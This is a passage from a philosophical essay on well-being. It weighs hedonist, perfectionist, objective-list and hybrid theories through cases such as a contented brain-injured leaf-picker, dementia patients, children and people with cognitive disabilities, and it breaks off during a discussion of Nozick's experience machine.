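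Perfectionism in the stronger sense, on which using our capacities benefits us in itself, has trouble with ordinary choices. Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, describes Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62 who is about to retire to a villa in Tuscany, near good friends and her grandchildren. When a crisis breaks out abroad, her government asks her to help prevent a war. She accepts, works for another six years and has five years of retirement before she dies of a stroke. If she had refused, she would have had eleven years of good company, food and country walks. Taking the job makes fuller use of her abilities and is more admirable than retiring, but Haybron thinks it plainly leaves her worse off. If her superiors treated her decision as no sacrifice, she would be right to feel insulted.

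Another of Haybron's characters, Frank, is a successful artist and happy bachelor who adopts a friend's orphaned child. The child needs so much care that Frank gives up sailing, chess, his jazz band and most of his serious painting. He becomes more admirable while exercising fewer of his capacities. Haybron concludes that perfectionists have conflated being admirable with actualising one's potential. If well-being depends on being admirable, Frank's sacrifice has made him better off, which is hard to believe. If it depends on actualising one's potential, perfectionism loses its traditional link to virtue.

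Someone who wants to explain what the leaf-picker lacks can give up that link without much loss, since nobody accuses him of vice. Angela's case is harder, but in Tuscany she keeps her judgement, her friendships and her love of reading. Her case shows that using one's abilities even more needn't make a good life better, but not that she could lose all of those abilities and be no worse off as long as she enjoyed the walks.

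Perfectionists also have difficulty explaining why suffering is bad. Haybron asks whether a child with leukaemia is unfortunate only because her pain stops her from functioning well. Surely the pain is bad for her mainly because of how it feels, and we restore her functioning partly to relieve it. So capacities can't be the whole of well-being, even if losing them is one way for a life to go badly.

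### The worth of what one enjoys

Objective-list theorists can count pleasure and capacities separately. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, lists five things that benefit us in themselves: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. To test a candidate, he imagines two lives as alike as possible, except that one has more of it. If the life with more is better for the person who lives it, and none of the other goods explains the difference, the candidate belongs on the list.

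The leaf-picker lacks several things on Hooker's list. He has plenty of pleasure and may have a friend in the sister who visits him, but he achieves little and knows little. Hooker says that a person lacks autonomy if a brain injury prevents her from assessing her own value judgements, which may well be the leaf-picker's situation. The child has pleasure and friendship, and is quickly acquiring knowledge.

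The grass-counter is a more awkward case for Hooker. He follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in holding that achievements are more significant when they are extended and difficult. Counting every blade of grass in Hyde Park would be extremely extended and difficult. Yet Hooker says that merely fulfilling a desire to count grass wouldn't benefit anyone, though the pleasure of counting might. So he needs another reason to deny that finishing the count is a significant achievement. One such reason could be that nobody learns anything worth knowing from it.

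Hooker distinguishes between deep and shallow knowledge in a similar way. Deep knowledge, such as a basic truth of biology, explains many other things, while shallow knowledge, such as the batting averages of a team's middling players in one month thirty-three years ago, explains almost nothing. He adds that knowing one's own failings can be more important than knowing physics, so the knowledge that matters isn't confined to people with a good education.

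On this view, each of the five goods benefits a person even without the others. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests that we may need them in combination. He argues that some hedonists assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts when they infer from cases like Crisp's joyless novelist that all the value lies in the pleasure. A key and a lock may each be useless alone, but it doesn't follow that all their usefulness together comes from the key.

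Parfit suggests that a person's good may consist in having knowledge, rational activity, love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Hedonists and objective-list theorists would then each have mistaken half of a good life for the whole. This is the clearest version of the hybrid view, and it implies that the leaf-picker's delight has little or no value for him if leaves aren't worth delighting in.

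That seems too severe. Hooker imagines Ajay, who discovers a drink that he can savour each night before bed. The drink serves none of Ajay's goals, but surely it makes him slightly better off. But the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that well-being consists in the wholehearted pursuit of worthwhile goals, said that enjoying the sight of a rose doesn't make his life better unless he is the sort of person who makes room for flowers. The rose probably makes little difference to his life as a whole, but it is hard to believe that it makes none. If Ajay's drink does him some good, a whole day's delight in leaves must do the patient some good too.

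### Whether depth is a further good

We can apply Hooker's test to depth itself. Imagine two people with the same pleasures, friendships, achievements, knowledge and autonomy, but one has a deeper life. It is hard to see how their lives could differ. If we say that one has closer friends or understands more, we are giving her more of a good already on the list. In this sense, "depth" seems to be a word for how much friendship, knowledge and achievement a person has, so adding it as a sixth good would count those goods twice.

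Two women could differ in affective depth even if their friendships were equally close and their lives had been equally pleasant until now. One might be steady, while the other could fall into despair at the first bad news. Haybron's account identifies a real difference between them. But a hedonist can explain it by saying that the steadier woman is likely to enjoy the future more, and in any case it is the leaf-picker who is steady.

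Another way to avoid double counting may be to treat depth as a fact about how pleasure and the other goods fit together. One scholar might have great knowledge that bores her and get all her pleasure from eating crisps. A second might have the same knowledge, enjoy it and get the same total pleasure. Hooker agrees that the best life is one in which we wholeheartedly pursue worthwhile goals and succeed. If the second scholar is better off than the first, the fit between her pleasure and her knowledge has a value that the list leaves out. On Parfit's suggestion, that fit would account for nearly all the value.

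Depth may not be part of well-being if hedonists are right that we confuse well-being with dignity and achievement. Haybron explains how we could confuse them. When we ask what to aim at in life, we naturally think of a life that is good all things considered, and we may not notice that we have stopped asking what benefits us.

Hooker's "sympathy test" helps somewhat here. He observes that we feel sorry for people who lack friends, knowledge or autonomy without getting more of some other good in return, but not for people merely because they fail to be moral. Sympathy makes sense only if we think someone is badly off, so it tracks our beliefs about well-being better than admiration does. Many people would feel sorry for the leaf-picker even after learning how much he enjoys himself, which suggests they think he lacks something good for him. However, the test shows only what people believe,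 and a hedonist can say that the belief is mistaken. The test is also harder to apply to the grass-counter, because people would disagree about whether to pity him.

### Adding depth to pleasure or multiplying by it

Suppose we score a person's pleasure minus pain as *p*, and the depth of their life as *d*, between 0 and 1. A theory like Hooker's adds the two, because each good counts by itself. A theory like Parfit's composite multiplies them, because neither is worth anything without the other. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the two rules. The 5 in the adding rule is an arbitrary weight for depth.

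| | *p* | *d* | Adding: *p* + 5*d* | Multiplying: *p* × *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary adult | 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 4 |
| Grieving adult | −2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −1.8 |

The ordinary adult scores higher than the patient under both rules. Under the adding rule, the patient keeps the full benefit of his shallow joy and is only half a point behind. He would overtake her if his pleasure rose from 8 to 9, or if the weight for depth were below about 4.3. Under the multiplying rule, he would need a pleasure score of 40 to match her. Multiplying therefore suits people who think no realistic amount of delight could make up for what he has lost, while adding suits those who think his delight obviously does him a lot of good.

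The rules disagree more sharply about deep suffering. Under the adding rule, depth is good for the grieving woman. If she felt just as bad over something trivial, with a depth of 0.1, her score would fall from 2.5 to −1.5. This fits the thought that she is better off for having loved someone enough to mourn him. Under the multiplying rule, depth makes her suffering worse, since the same pain over something trivial would score only −0.2. This also has some appeal, because grief affects what is central to her life in a way that a bad cold does not.

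But multiplying has consequences that are very hard to accept. It implies that an operation would do the woman good if it made her shallow but left her just as sad. It also implies that a year of agonising toothache, with a pleasure score of −8 and a depth of 0.1, is better than her year of grief, because −0.8 is higher than −1.8. We could repair the rule by multiplying only pleasures and counting pains in full, so that the toothache scores −8 and the grief −2. But we would still have to explain why a pleasure needs a worthy object to benefit us much, while a pain can harm us without any object.

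The adding rule also has a difficulty with grief. If the woman grieves for one year and then returns to the level of the ordinary adult, she needs twelve more years to catch up with someone who picked up leaves throughout. Under the multiplying rule, one ordinary year is enough to put her ahead. If her grief never lifted, both rules would imply that she'd be better off as the patient.

Parfit recalls an example of Griffin's that tests both rules. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. If we use the grieving woman's figures for the torment and the patient's for the euphoria, both rules imply that Freud chose the state that was worse for him. The adding rule would support his choice only if depth had a weight of more than 12.5. Theories that appeal to his preferences don't need such a weight. On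 one that Parfit describes, Freud's life went better because it went as he preferred.

Someone who likes the adding rule can keep pleasure from outweighing everything else without switching to multiplication. Hooker thinks that each good benefits us less the more of it we already have. A person with many achievements and no friends gains much more from a first friendship than from another achievement. We can represent this by adding square roots, so that well-being is √*p* + √(5*d*) when *p* isn't negative. The patient then scores about 3.5 and the ordinary adult about 4.2, and her lead grows from 6 per cent to 20 per cent. The patient's delight still counts by itself, as Ajay's drink does. This rule seems closer to what most people think about the patient than either of the simpler rules, but it leaves open how to count deep suffering.

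### Elitism about simple lives

A shepherd loves his family, knows his hills well and has never finished a book. Whether a theory that values depth ranks his well-being below a professor's depends on what depth is. He will probably rank lower if depth is the complexity of the abilities one uses, but he may well rank higher if it is a steady and pervasive happiness. Hooker's list includes friendship, which the shepherd has, and self-knowledge, which he may have and which counts for more than knowing general truths about physics. Kraut's theory is more open to the objection that it ranks the shepherd too low if, as Theunissen says, Kraut's examples have taken an "intellectualist turn" towards listening to music and considering arguments. But watching the weather come in over a hill one has known for forty years can be a rich experience too.

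The grass-counter is harder to defend in this way, and a depth theorist has to say that his life could be going better for him. If he really is missing something, Hooker's sympathy is a more fitting response than contempt, and nothing follows about his rights or his worth as a person. Hedonists also rank lives, and few people call them elitist for placing a melancholy poet's life below a cheerful estate agent's.

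People are likely to overrate whatever they are good at. Someone who scores the depth of strangers' lives will tend to give high scores to lives like her own, and this mistake may do real harm when she judges people with cognitive disabilities. That is a reason to give low scores only where a great deal is plainly missing, but not a reason to think everyone's score must be the same.

### Goods that leave their owner cold

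Haybron objects that a person could achieve a perfection while responding to it with "nothing but pain and revulsion". He thinks well-being must be connected to a creature's goals, broadly understood to include its tendencies to welcome some things and recoil from others. We use the idea of well-being to decide who needs our help, and it would be strange to help people towards something that no part of them wants or could come to like. Excellence, by contrast, helps us decide whom to admire, trust or imitate.

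Hooker accepts that a good can benefit someone who doesn't welcome it. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years and finally sees that it has been one of the most important things in her life. She thinks she was better off all along than she realised. He argues that if this is true, it would still have been true if she had died before seeing it. He agrees that her distress counts against the benefit. But the example persuades us partly because she changes her mind. If she had resented the relationship to the end, we'd have little reason to trust our own opinion of it over hers.

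On a hybrid view, nothing benefits us unless we like it, so an unwelcome friendship does no good. But the leaf-picker can still complain that such a theory is alien to him, for the opposite reason. He loves his leaves, and the theory implies that loving them does him little or no good. Kauppinen's account of happiness in *Virtue, Happiness, and Emotion* avoids this complaint. He holds that being happy is roughly having mostly positive feelings about things that are important to you. If we took the same approach to well-being, we would no longer need to ask whether leaves deserve anyone's delight. But if leaves are important to the patient, we could also no longer conclude that he is missing something.

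On any theory, if depth depends entirely on what the patient now cares about, his happiness is as deep as anyone's. We can call it shallow only by appealing to something he doesn't care about, such as his former self, a typical human life or the real importance of things. His injury gives us some reason to set aside his indifference, just as it gave us some reason to set aside his preference in Mill's test. That reason doesn't apply to the grass-counter, who is uninjured and could have thought carefully about what he wants.

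### The lack of an agreed test

The delighted leaf-picker's happiness is deep by Haybron's marks of depth but shallow on nearly every other account. Even people who agree about what depth is may disagree about how much of it he has. His ranking against the ordinary adult depends on that amount, and nobody knows how to measure it. If we count his sister's visits and raise his depth from 0.1 to 0.2, he ties with the ordinary adult under the simple adding rule. At 0.5, he ties under the multiplying rule.

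Pleasure has no unit either, and hedonists still make sensible comparisons when they change one thing at a time. We can do the same with depth. A patient who recognises his sister has more of a relationship with her than one who takes her for a nurse. A listener who can follow a fugue gets more out of it than one who hears only a pleasant noise. People can agree about such pairs without agreeing on whether friendship is deeper than mathematics. We seldom need to settle that question to compare the patient with an ordinary adult, because the adult has more of both. But these comparisons don't show how much extra pleasure would make up for the difference.

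## Why the same contentment may suit a child and not an adult

Depth can't fully explain our reaction to the leaf-picker, because a baby has even less of it than he does. She has achieved nothing, knows almost nothing and can't yet reason, but nobody feels sorry for her if she is contented. If a man of forty ended up in her condition, his friends would be horrified. Perhaps the same contentment is worth less to him than to her, or perhaps it is worth the same to both and his friends are reacting to something else.

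### What Nagel's patient has lost

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, imagines an intelligent person whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, so he has no cares. Nagel expects most people to see this as a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself, though he agrees that a contented infant isn't unfortunate. He also raises the objection that the man doesn't mind his condition, and that nobody pitied him when he was in the same condition at three months old. On this objection, there is also nobody left to pity, because the intelligent adult is gone.

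Nagel answers that anyone making this objection is considering only the oversized baby in front of us, and should also consider the person he was and could be now. Many misfortunes depend on someone's history and possibilities, just as we can't tell whether a bank balance of £1,000 is a disaster without knowing what it was last week. It may be hard to say when the man suffers such a misfortune, but Nagel points out that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV even though there is no good answer to when that was true.

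This explains how the injury could be bad for the man, but it doesn't show that his present state is bad. Nagel uses the example to explain how death can be bad for us, and he thinks death is bad because we lose our life, not because of the condition of being dead. We can treat the injury the same way. The man has lost a better life, but his remaining pleasures may do him as much good as they would do a baby.

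But we can call this a loss only if we think his adult life was better. Suppose he has forty years left, and that pleasure minus pain would have averaged 5 a year without the injury but averages 6 with it. Bentham's formula gives 200 without the injury and 240 with it, so a hedonist should conclude that the injury did him good. Loss can therefore explain why we pity the man and not the baby only if his adult life contained goods besides pleasure. Nagel believes it did, because people widely regard perception, desire, activity and thought as great benefits in themselves, even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. A hedonist who rejects this can say that we learned to feel such pity from cases in which these injuries make people suffer. Fanciullo likewise explains our alarm at the leaf-picker as a learned reaction.

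Losing a possibility also has to count as a loss. If the girl threatened by the virus is four years old, she has no adult mind to lose. Nagel can still explain why her father should give her the cure, because he thinks it's a misfortune for someone's natural development to be stopped. But it's hard to say which possibilities count. He thinks blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and wouldn't be one for us if it were the natural human condition. By that reasoning, if everyone kept the mind of a four-year-old for life, nobody would be unfortunate. Nagel isn't sure that normality matters that much. If we were all going to die after six months of agony, the agony wouldn't be less unpleasant because everyone suffered it, and he asks why a deprivation should be different.

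Some people will doubt that the man has survived, as with an adult who goes back to a child's mind. If he hasn't survived, the injury was a kind of death, and we can't infer from our horror whether contentment is enough for well-being. This doubt is much weaker in the leaf-picker's case, since he may remember his childhood and recognise his sister.

### Whether his earlier values still count

On an own-values view, the injured man's state could be bad for him because it's so far from anything he cared about. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, argues that a life goes well for someone who can endorse it given his own priorities. A man who discovers that his achievements or other people's affection were a deception will probably feel hurt and angry. Sumner takes this as evidence that the man cared about how things really were, not only how they seemed.

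In a later book, *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner identified an adult's well-being with "authentic happiness", meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. As Skelton explains in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, Sumner thinks a small child fares well if she feels satisfied or fulfilled by her life. On this view, the same contentment can be enough for a small child but not for an adult, because only the adult's has to be informed and autonomous.

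It's less clear which standard applies to Nagel's patient. His happiness isn't authentic, so it doesn't count as well-being by the adult standard, though he is doing very well by the child's. Children are exempt from the adult standard because they lack certain abilities, and he lacks them too, so the fact that he is forty doesn't settle the question.

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, proposes that it is good for people to realise their values through their own activity. To value something, we must not only want it but also identify with the attitude as part of who we are and let it guide our decisions. The theory gives more weight to values that matter more to us, but it counts only the values we have at the time. If Nagel's patient was once devoted to chess, he no longer values it, so he does not fail to realise a value by never playing again. To explain why his present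 life is bad for him, someone with an own-values view has to count values the patient no longer has.

### Dementia and the question of which self decides

Philosophers have argued about former values mostly in connection with dementia. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes Rupina, who signed a document refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she ever developed Alzheimer's disease. She knew that some patients are quite happy, but she didn't want the last part of her life to be like that. Rupina is now in the middle stage of the disease. She enjoys most of her days, cares about many things and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia, antibiotics will probably save her. Hawkins stresses that many patients are anxious and frightened, so Rupina isn't typical.

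Dworkin (1986), a legal philosopher, observed that we can consider someone with dementia as she is now or in the light of her whole life, and that what is best for her now may not make her life better overall. He developed the idea in his book *Life's Dominion*. As Hawkins reconstructs it, his argument about a patient like Rupina runs as follows:

1. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding unpleasantness, and critical interests, which reflect their judgements about what makes a life good.
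2. At this stage of the disease, Rupina has only experiential interests of her own.
3. Critical interests matter more to how well someone's life goes.
4. It can be good for her to have her earlier critical interests satisfied, even if she can't appreciate it.
5. So it is best for her, and not just respectful of her wishes, to let her die.

Hawkins points out that Rupina would know she was ill, understand that she was in danger and be frightened. Her case therefore differs from the usual examples of desires that come true without our knowledge, such as a stranger's recovery that we never hear about.

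The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks that a patient's interests depend on the patient's current abilities. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, she would set aside the earlier wishes of patients with incurable dementia who enjoy their lives. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) quotes her calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. If she is right, the leaf-picker's former ambitions don't affect how well he is doing.

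Franklin-Hall tests such claims on less dramatic cases than Rupina's. Mr Amato is fairly content in a care home, but he wanders about half undressed, and the staff don't bother to stop him because he doesn't mind. He used to think modesty was essential to a dignified life, and his children are upset. Ms Bell, who still lives in her own house, takes real joy in giving away family heirlooms, though keeping them in the family once meant a great deal to her.

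Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects Dworkin's claim that patients like these can no longer form critical interests. She thinks people can value things without a view of their lives as a whole, as long as they can say what is good about those things and could in principle change their minds. In later work, she required only that a person be able to care about something in a sustained way. Ms Bell cares about making her friends happy, so what is good for her depends on her present outlook, as it would for any woman who had changed her mind about heirlooms. Jaworska would consult a patient's former values only after the patient could no longer care about anything.

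Her view treats the leaf-picker and Nagel's patient differently. If the leaf-picker cares about his sister, we should judge his life by his present outlook, and it may be going well. Nagel's patient probably can't care about anything for long, so we should judge his life by what he used to value. But suppose the leaf-picker's condition gets worse until he no longer cares about his sister. His old ambition to be a surgeon, which had no bearing on his good for twenty years, would suddenly count again. Franklin-Hall asks why former values should work like this, since it's odd to ignore them in healthy people but count them when someone can no longer care.

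He proposes that a former value still counts unless the person is answerable for having given it up. A healthy woman who loses interest in heirlooms understands why she once treasured them, so she has revised her values. If Ms Bell can no longer understand why she treasured hers, she hasn't revised that value, and it remains her last real judgement. Her present joy in giving counts too. On this proposal, the leaf-picker's joy in his sister's visits is good for him, but the loss of his work is bad for him if he can no longer understand why it mattered.

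This fits the mixed feelings many people have about him. But it also makes his misfortune depend on what he happened to value. Suppose he had always envied people without responsibilities and had often said he would love to spend his days picking up leaves. His last real verdict would then favour the life he has, and he would have lost nothing by his own standards. Yet a kind sister who knew this would probably still grieve for him.

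Hawkins thinks that past desires never help to determine what is good for someone now. We may have moral reasons to respect a competent adult's decisions, but she argues that this is separate from whether those decisions benefit the person. People can achieve exactly what they value and find that they are no better off. She also denies that we have a reason, for a person's sake, to do something just because it would make their life better as a whole. For example, a mountaineer's life might make a better story if it ended on the summit of Everest, but no friend would leave her there to die for her own good.

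It's very plausible that Rupina should have the antibiotics if her own good is all that matters, but the disease may still have harmed her. Suppose her remaining years are worth 10 to her as they are, that they would have been worth 30 with a healthy mind, and that death is worth 0. The antibiotics then make her 10 points better off, although the disease has made her 20 points worse off. Dworkin and Hawkins disagree about whether she is better off alive with dementia than dead. The father who gives his daughter the cure for the virus is choosing between a contented life and a fuller one, so Hawkins's conclusion about Rupina doesn't count against his choice.

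Hershenov (2016) thinks Dworkin can't explain why a patient with dementia would have an interest in a cure, because her old critical interests haven't survived the damage to her brain and she may have no wish to recover. Dworkin could reply that Rupina's earlier wish to avoid dementia still counts. He couldn't give the same reply about a four-year-old who catches the virus, because she has never had a view about how her life should go.

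Her father can't appeal to her present wishes either. Skelton argues that young children want too few things for their desires to cover everything that is good for them. He also thinks we can't appeal to what the girl would want for herself if she were fully informed, because informing her that fully would mean turning her into an adult, who might not see things from a child's point of view. So her own values can't explain why the cure would be good for her. Hershenov instead says that we have some interests because of the kind of being we are.

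### Whether children have a different kind of good

Skelton thinks a theory of well-being may be right about young children even if it doesn't apply to adults or animals. On his hybrid view, a young child's good consists in enjoying things worth enjoying, including intellectual activity, loving relationships and play. He thinks an afternoon of playing with friends is better for a child than an afternoon of passively watching television, even if she would be equally happy during both and neither would make her happier later.

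He also thinks none of these things benefits a young child without happiness. In his example, a girl works hard and happily at ice hockey until she makes the top team, and then feels nothing when she plays. Skelton thinks she is no longer faring well. Happiness in something worthless does a child some good, as when she enjoys a sweet drink or laughs at a silly joke, but he calls this a low form of welfare.

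If Skelton is right, the leaf-picker's contentment wouldn't fully suit a child either. If a healthy four-year-old spent every day for a year happily picking up leaves, never playing with anyone and learning nothing, her parents would worry, and not only about her future. When we think of happy children, we usually picture them playing, learning and being fond of people. So when we contrast the child with the patient, we are partly contrasting a rich kind of contentment with a poor one. Only in very young babies does the contentment look much the same as the patient's.

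Kraut's earlier theory, in *What Is Good and Why* (2007), explains this without treating children as a special case. He held that people flourish by developing and enjoying the use of their physical, sensory, emotional, social and intellectual powers. A baby learning to grasp a spoon is doing well because she is using and extending the powers she has. An adult who can manage only that has lost most of his powers. But the leaf-picker may also be using every power he has left, so Kraut needs to explain why the powers he has lost still matter to his well-being. He can't just say that the baby is developing and the leaf-picker isn't, because a healthy woman of seventy may have finished developing and still be flourishing.

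Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, argues against having one theory for babies and another for adults. He imagines Baby, who feels much pleasure and almost no pain. Suppose hedonism is true of Baby, and his pleasure minus pain averages 6. Suppose also that adults fare well only if they achieve things they value, and that valuing something requires believing it is good. Once Baby becomes able to value things, the adult theory applies to him. If a few weeks pass before he values anything, his well-being drops from 6 to 0 at best, even though his pleasures stay the same. Lin finds it implausible that Baby could become so much worse off just by gaining an ability. He concludes that if a theory is false of newborns because it requires too much sophistication, we should think it is false of adults too.

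A defender of separate theories could say that the change is gradual, with pleasure counting a little less each year as the child matures. That would avoid a sudden drop, but a happy young man who valued nothing would still end up with a score of 0. If a brain injury then destroyed his ability to value things, we would have to judge him as a baby again. His score would rise from 0 to 6 although he felt no different, which has the strange implication that the injury was one of the best things that had ever happened to him.

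Lin's argument counts against Sumner's adult theory, but not against theories that treat pleasure as one good among several, since those apply to babies too. On such a theory, 6 points of pleasure do the leaf-picker as much good as they do Baby, and he is worse off than a healthy adult only because he has less of the other goods. So we don't need to suppose that contentment loses its value when we grow up.

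In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin gives a general defence of invariabilism, the view that one theory of well-being fits everyone. In *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, Fletcher argues that many objections to hedonism, desire theories and objective lists arise because those theories have to fit everyone. Independence, for example, looks like an important good for a woman of thirty and an odd one for a child of two. But one theory can imply that different things are good for different people. A hedonist can say that a rattle is good for a baby and a novel is good for her mother because each gives pleasure, and Kraut can say that crawling is good for the baby and conversation for the mother. To show that we need two theories, Fletcher has to find a benefit to only one of them that no shared explanation covers.

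### Whether childhood is good for children

Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, describes two people who take pills that interfere with growing up. Erin's pills have kept her a child in body and mind at 55, though she is well cared for. Dane's pills sped up his development, so at six he is physically and mentally a grown man. Tomlin feels that both have suffered some harm. If Erin was harmed, being an adult seems better for her than being a child, and if Dane was harmed, childhood must offer something he missed.

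Samantha Brennan suggests that if we miss a certain kind of play as children, we can't easily make up for it later. Anca Gheaus says that children take more pleasure than adults in sensations, ideas, people and places, and laugh more wholeheartedly. Tomlin replies that children also spend a lot of time in tears. He mentions a blog on which parents record why their children are crying, including one boy who was upset because his parents had correctly told him that his dinosaur was blue. Young children often sob uncontrollably, which most adults hardly ever do.

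Sarah Hannan argues in "Why Childhood Is Bad for Children" (2018) that being a child is bad for children overall, because they reason poorly about what to do, have no settled sense of who they are, need other people to control them and are extremely vulnerable. Each of these would be bad for an adult. But it isn't obvious that being controlled is bad in itself for someone who couldn't use her freedom. A two-year-old may hate it when her father holds her hand beside a busy road, but she loses much less than her mother would if someone insisted on holding her mother's hand there.

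Hannan's argument is more convincing as a comparison between childhood and adulthood. If well-being consists in the same thing for children and adults, a child may have a worthwhile life and still be worse off than she will be at thirty. Tomlin accepts that children are worse off if we judge them by adult standards. He doubts that people who had always lived as adults would take a pill that gave them a child's abilities for their last ten years. But someone could want a childhood without wanting it to come at the end of life or go on forever, since much of the pleasure of being a child comes from experiencing the world for the first time.

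Tomlin is inclined to think that children and adults have different goods. He argues that a change can make someone better or worse off only if we can measure her life before and after it by the same standard. If children and adults need different standards, becoming an adult doesn't benefit anyone, just as we can't say that a caterpillar gains by becoming a butterfly. Erin isn't worse off for remaining a child, nor is Dane for missing his childhood. Tomlin recognises that, by the same reasoning, someone who deteriorates from illness or old age might not be worse off, and says that we may have to accept this or give up the account.

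For Nagel's patient, accepting it would mean that the injury neither harmed nor benefited him, which is much harder to believe than that a baby and an adult share the same good. Tomlin tries to avoid the worst consequences for Erin by saying that a good childhood includes getting better at things, so her pills give her a bad childhood. This is sensible, but learning is also good for adults, which makes the two supposedly different goods look rather alike.

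We can explain our attitude to babies without supposing that they have a good of their own. A baby of three months can't have an adult's life yet, so her contentment doesn't deprive her of anything, and if all goes well she will have the other goods later. Erin, by contrast, had the chance of an adult life, and the pills took that chance away.

### People with lifelong cognitive disabilities

These explanations are uncomfortable to apply to real people. A woman born with a severe cognitive disability may be contented and greatly loved, but know little and never live independently. If the leaf-picker's life is missing something because he understands so little, hers seems to be too. Many people find this false as well as insulting. Hedonists avoid the problem, since they think she is doing as well as anyone else who feels as good.

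Nagel's appeal to loss may avoid it as well. She has never had a different mind, so no earlier self has disappeared, and she hasn't rejected her present life, as Rupina rejected hers in advance. But Nagel also counts the loss of possibilities, and it's unclear whether a different mind was ever possible for her.

In "Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice" (1996), Jeff McMahan, as Tomlin explains, distinguishes someone's level of well-being from whether she is unfortunate. McMahan thinks a chimpanzee has a lower level of well-being than we do, but that this isn't a misfortune for the chimpanzee, because we aren't the right beings to compare it with. Similarly, he doesn't think people who have been severely disabled from the start are unfortunate to lack greater abilities, because they never had the potential for them. Nagel's patient once had those abilities, so he is unfortunate even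 if his present level of well-being is the same as theirs.

McMahan rejects the idea that we should compare each individual with what is normal for its species. He imagines a chimpanzee that receives gene therapy soon after birth and grows up with the mind of a ten-year-old child. If brain damage then made it like other chimpanzees, it would be an ordinary member of its species, but it would surely have suffered a misfortune. This example supports the view that an individual's own past matters, whatever is normal for its species.

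It's harder to accept that so much depends on when a disability began. Two sisters might have the same severe disability, one because of a genetic condition and the other because of an infection in her first week of life. They have grown up together and enjoy the same things, and neither remembers life without the disability. On McMahan's view, only the sister who had the infection is unfortunate. But a new drug that could help them both talk would seem to benefit them equally, and it would be strange to offer it to one of them first because only she once had the potential to speak.

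McMahan's distinction also leaves the woman's well-being low, even if it implies that we shouldn't pity her. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, replied to him in "At the Margins of Moral Personhood" (2005). She objects to comparing people like her daughter with animals, and argues that philosophers who do so often know very little about the people they describe. She also denies that moral worth depends on having particular mental abilities. Sesha is somebody's child, and Kittay thinks that a list of abilities leaves out the moral importance of such relationships.

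As with the grass-counter, someone's level of well-being implies nothing about her moral worth, so Kittay's claim is compatible with any theory of well-being. McMahan makes well-being and moral worth harder to separate, because he says it is better to be a "higher form of being" and explains this by such a being's greater inherent worth. Someone can think that knowledge or friendship is good for us without agreeing with McMahan.

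Kittay's experience bears more directly on how well her daughter's life is going. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she recalls that she once thought the capacity for reason was central to being human, and that living with Sesha convinced her that it wasn't. Sesha loves her family, enjoys music and brings other people joy. These are important goods on almost any list, and a philosopher who pictured only what Sesha can't do would overlook them. Loving parents can also be biased, but Kittay knows far more about her daughter's life than someone who has read only a diagnosis.

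Her evidence counts strongly against theories that make well-being depend mainly on reasoning. It counts less against objective-list theories, because Sesha could be doing well in many respects and still gain something from being able to understand more. A theory that recognizes several goods also doesn't rank everyone with a cognitive disability below everyone without one. Many people with milder disabilities have jobs, close friends and strong opinions about how they want to live, and some of them are clearly better off than a brilliant man who has fallen out with everyone he knows.

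Hedonism has its own difficulty with disability, because the cure for the virus has a real counterpart. Doctors test newborns for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition that usually causes severe intellectual disability if untreated. The main treatment is a strict diet that many children dislike and that doctors now recommend for life. Most parents keep to it mainly for the child's sake, and they can do so without thinking that people who missed the treatment have bad lives. In practice the diet probably makes the child's life more pleasant overall, because the untreated condition can also cause seizures and distress. But if a child would be just as happy without the diet, hedonism implies that it does nothing for her own good.

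## How far our judgements about these cases can be trusted

Aristotle expects us to refuse to live with a child's mind, and Foot expects a kind father to refuse the operation. These refusals are good evidence about well-being only if people are responding to how well those lives would go, and not to fear, habit or a failure to imagine the lives properly. Most of the experiments that bear on this use Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful illusions.

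### The debunking argument

A debunking argument explains why people believe something without assuming that the belief is true. The hedonist's version has three parts:

- We prize knowledge and achievement because pursuing them has usually brought us pleasure, as in Fanciullo's account of how desires develop.
- We fear losing what we have, so a trade looks worse to us than it would to someone with nothing to lose.
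- We can't imagine the simpler life from within. An adult who pictures fifty years of sandcastles feels her own boredom, not the delight of someone who never tires of them.

The claim about pleasure and what we prize comes largely from Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Silverstein thinks pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The entry replies that most people who refuse the machine are turning down pleasure, which suggests that they want other things too. This is a good reply to the claim that we only ever aim at pleasure, but a weaker one to the claim that past pleasures taught us what to aim at. Fanciullo's version of the argument relies only on the second claim.

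Fear of loss and poor imagination are easier to test. If people refuse the machine because they are attached to their present lives, fewer should reject it when they believe they are already inside. If they refuse because the scenario is too strange to imagine, a more familiar one should change their answers.

### Why people refuse the machine

In Nozick's original 1974 scenario, scientists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank, so that you believe you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave this scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

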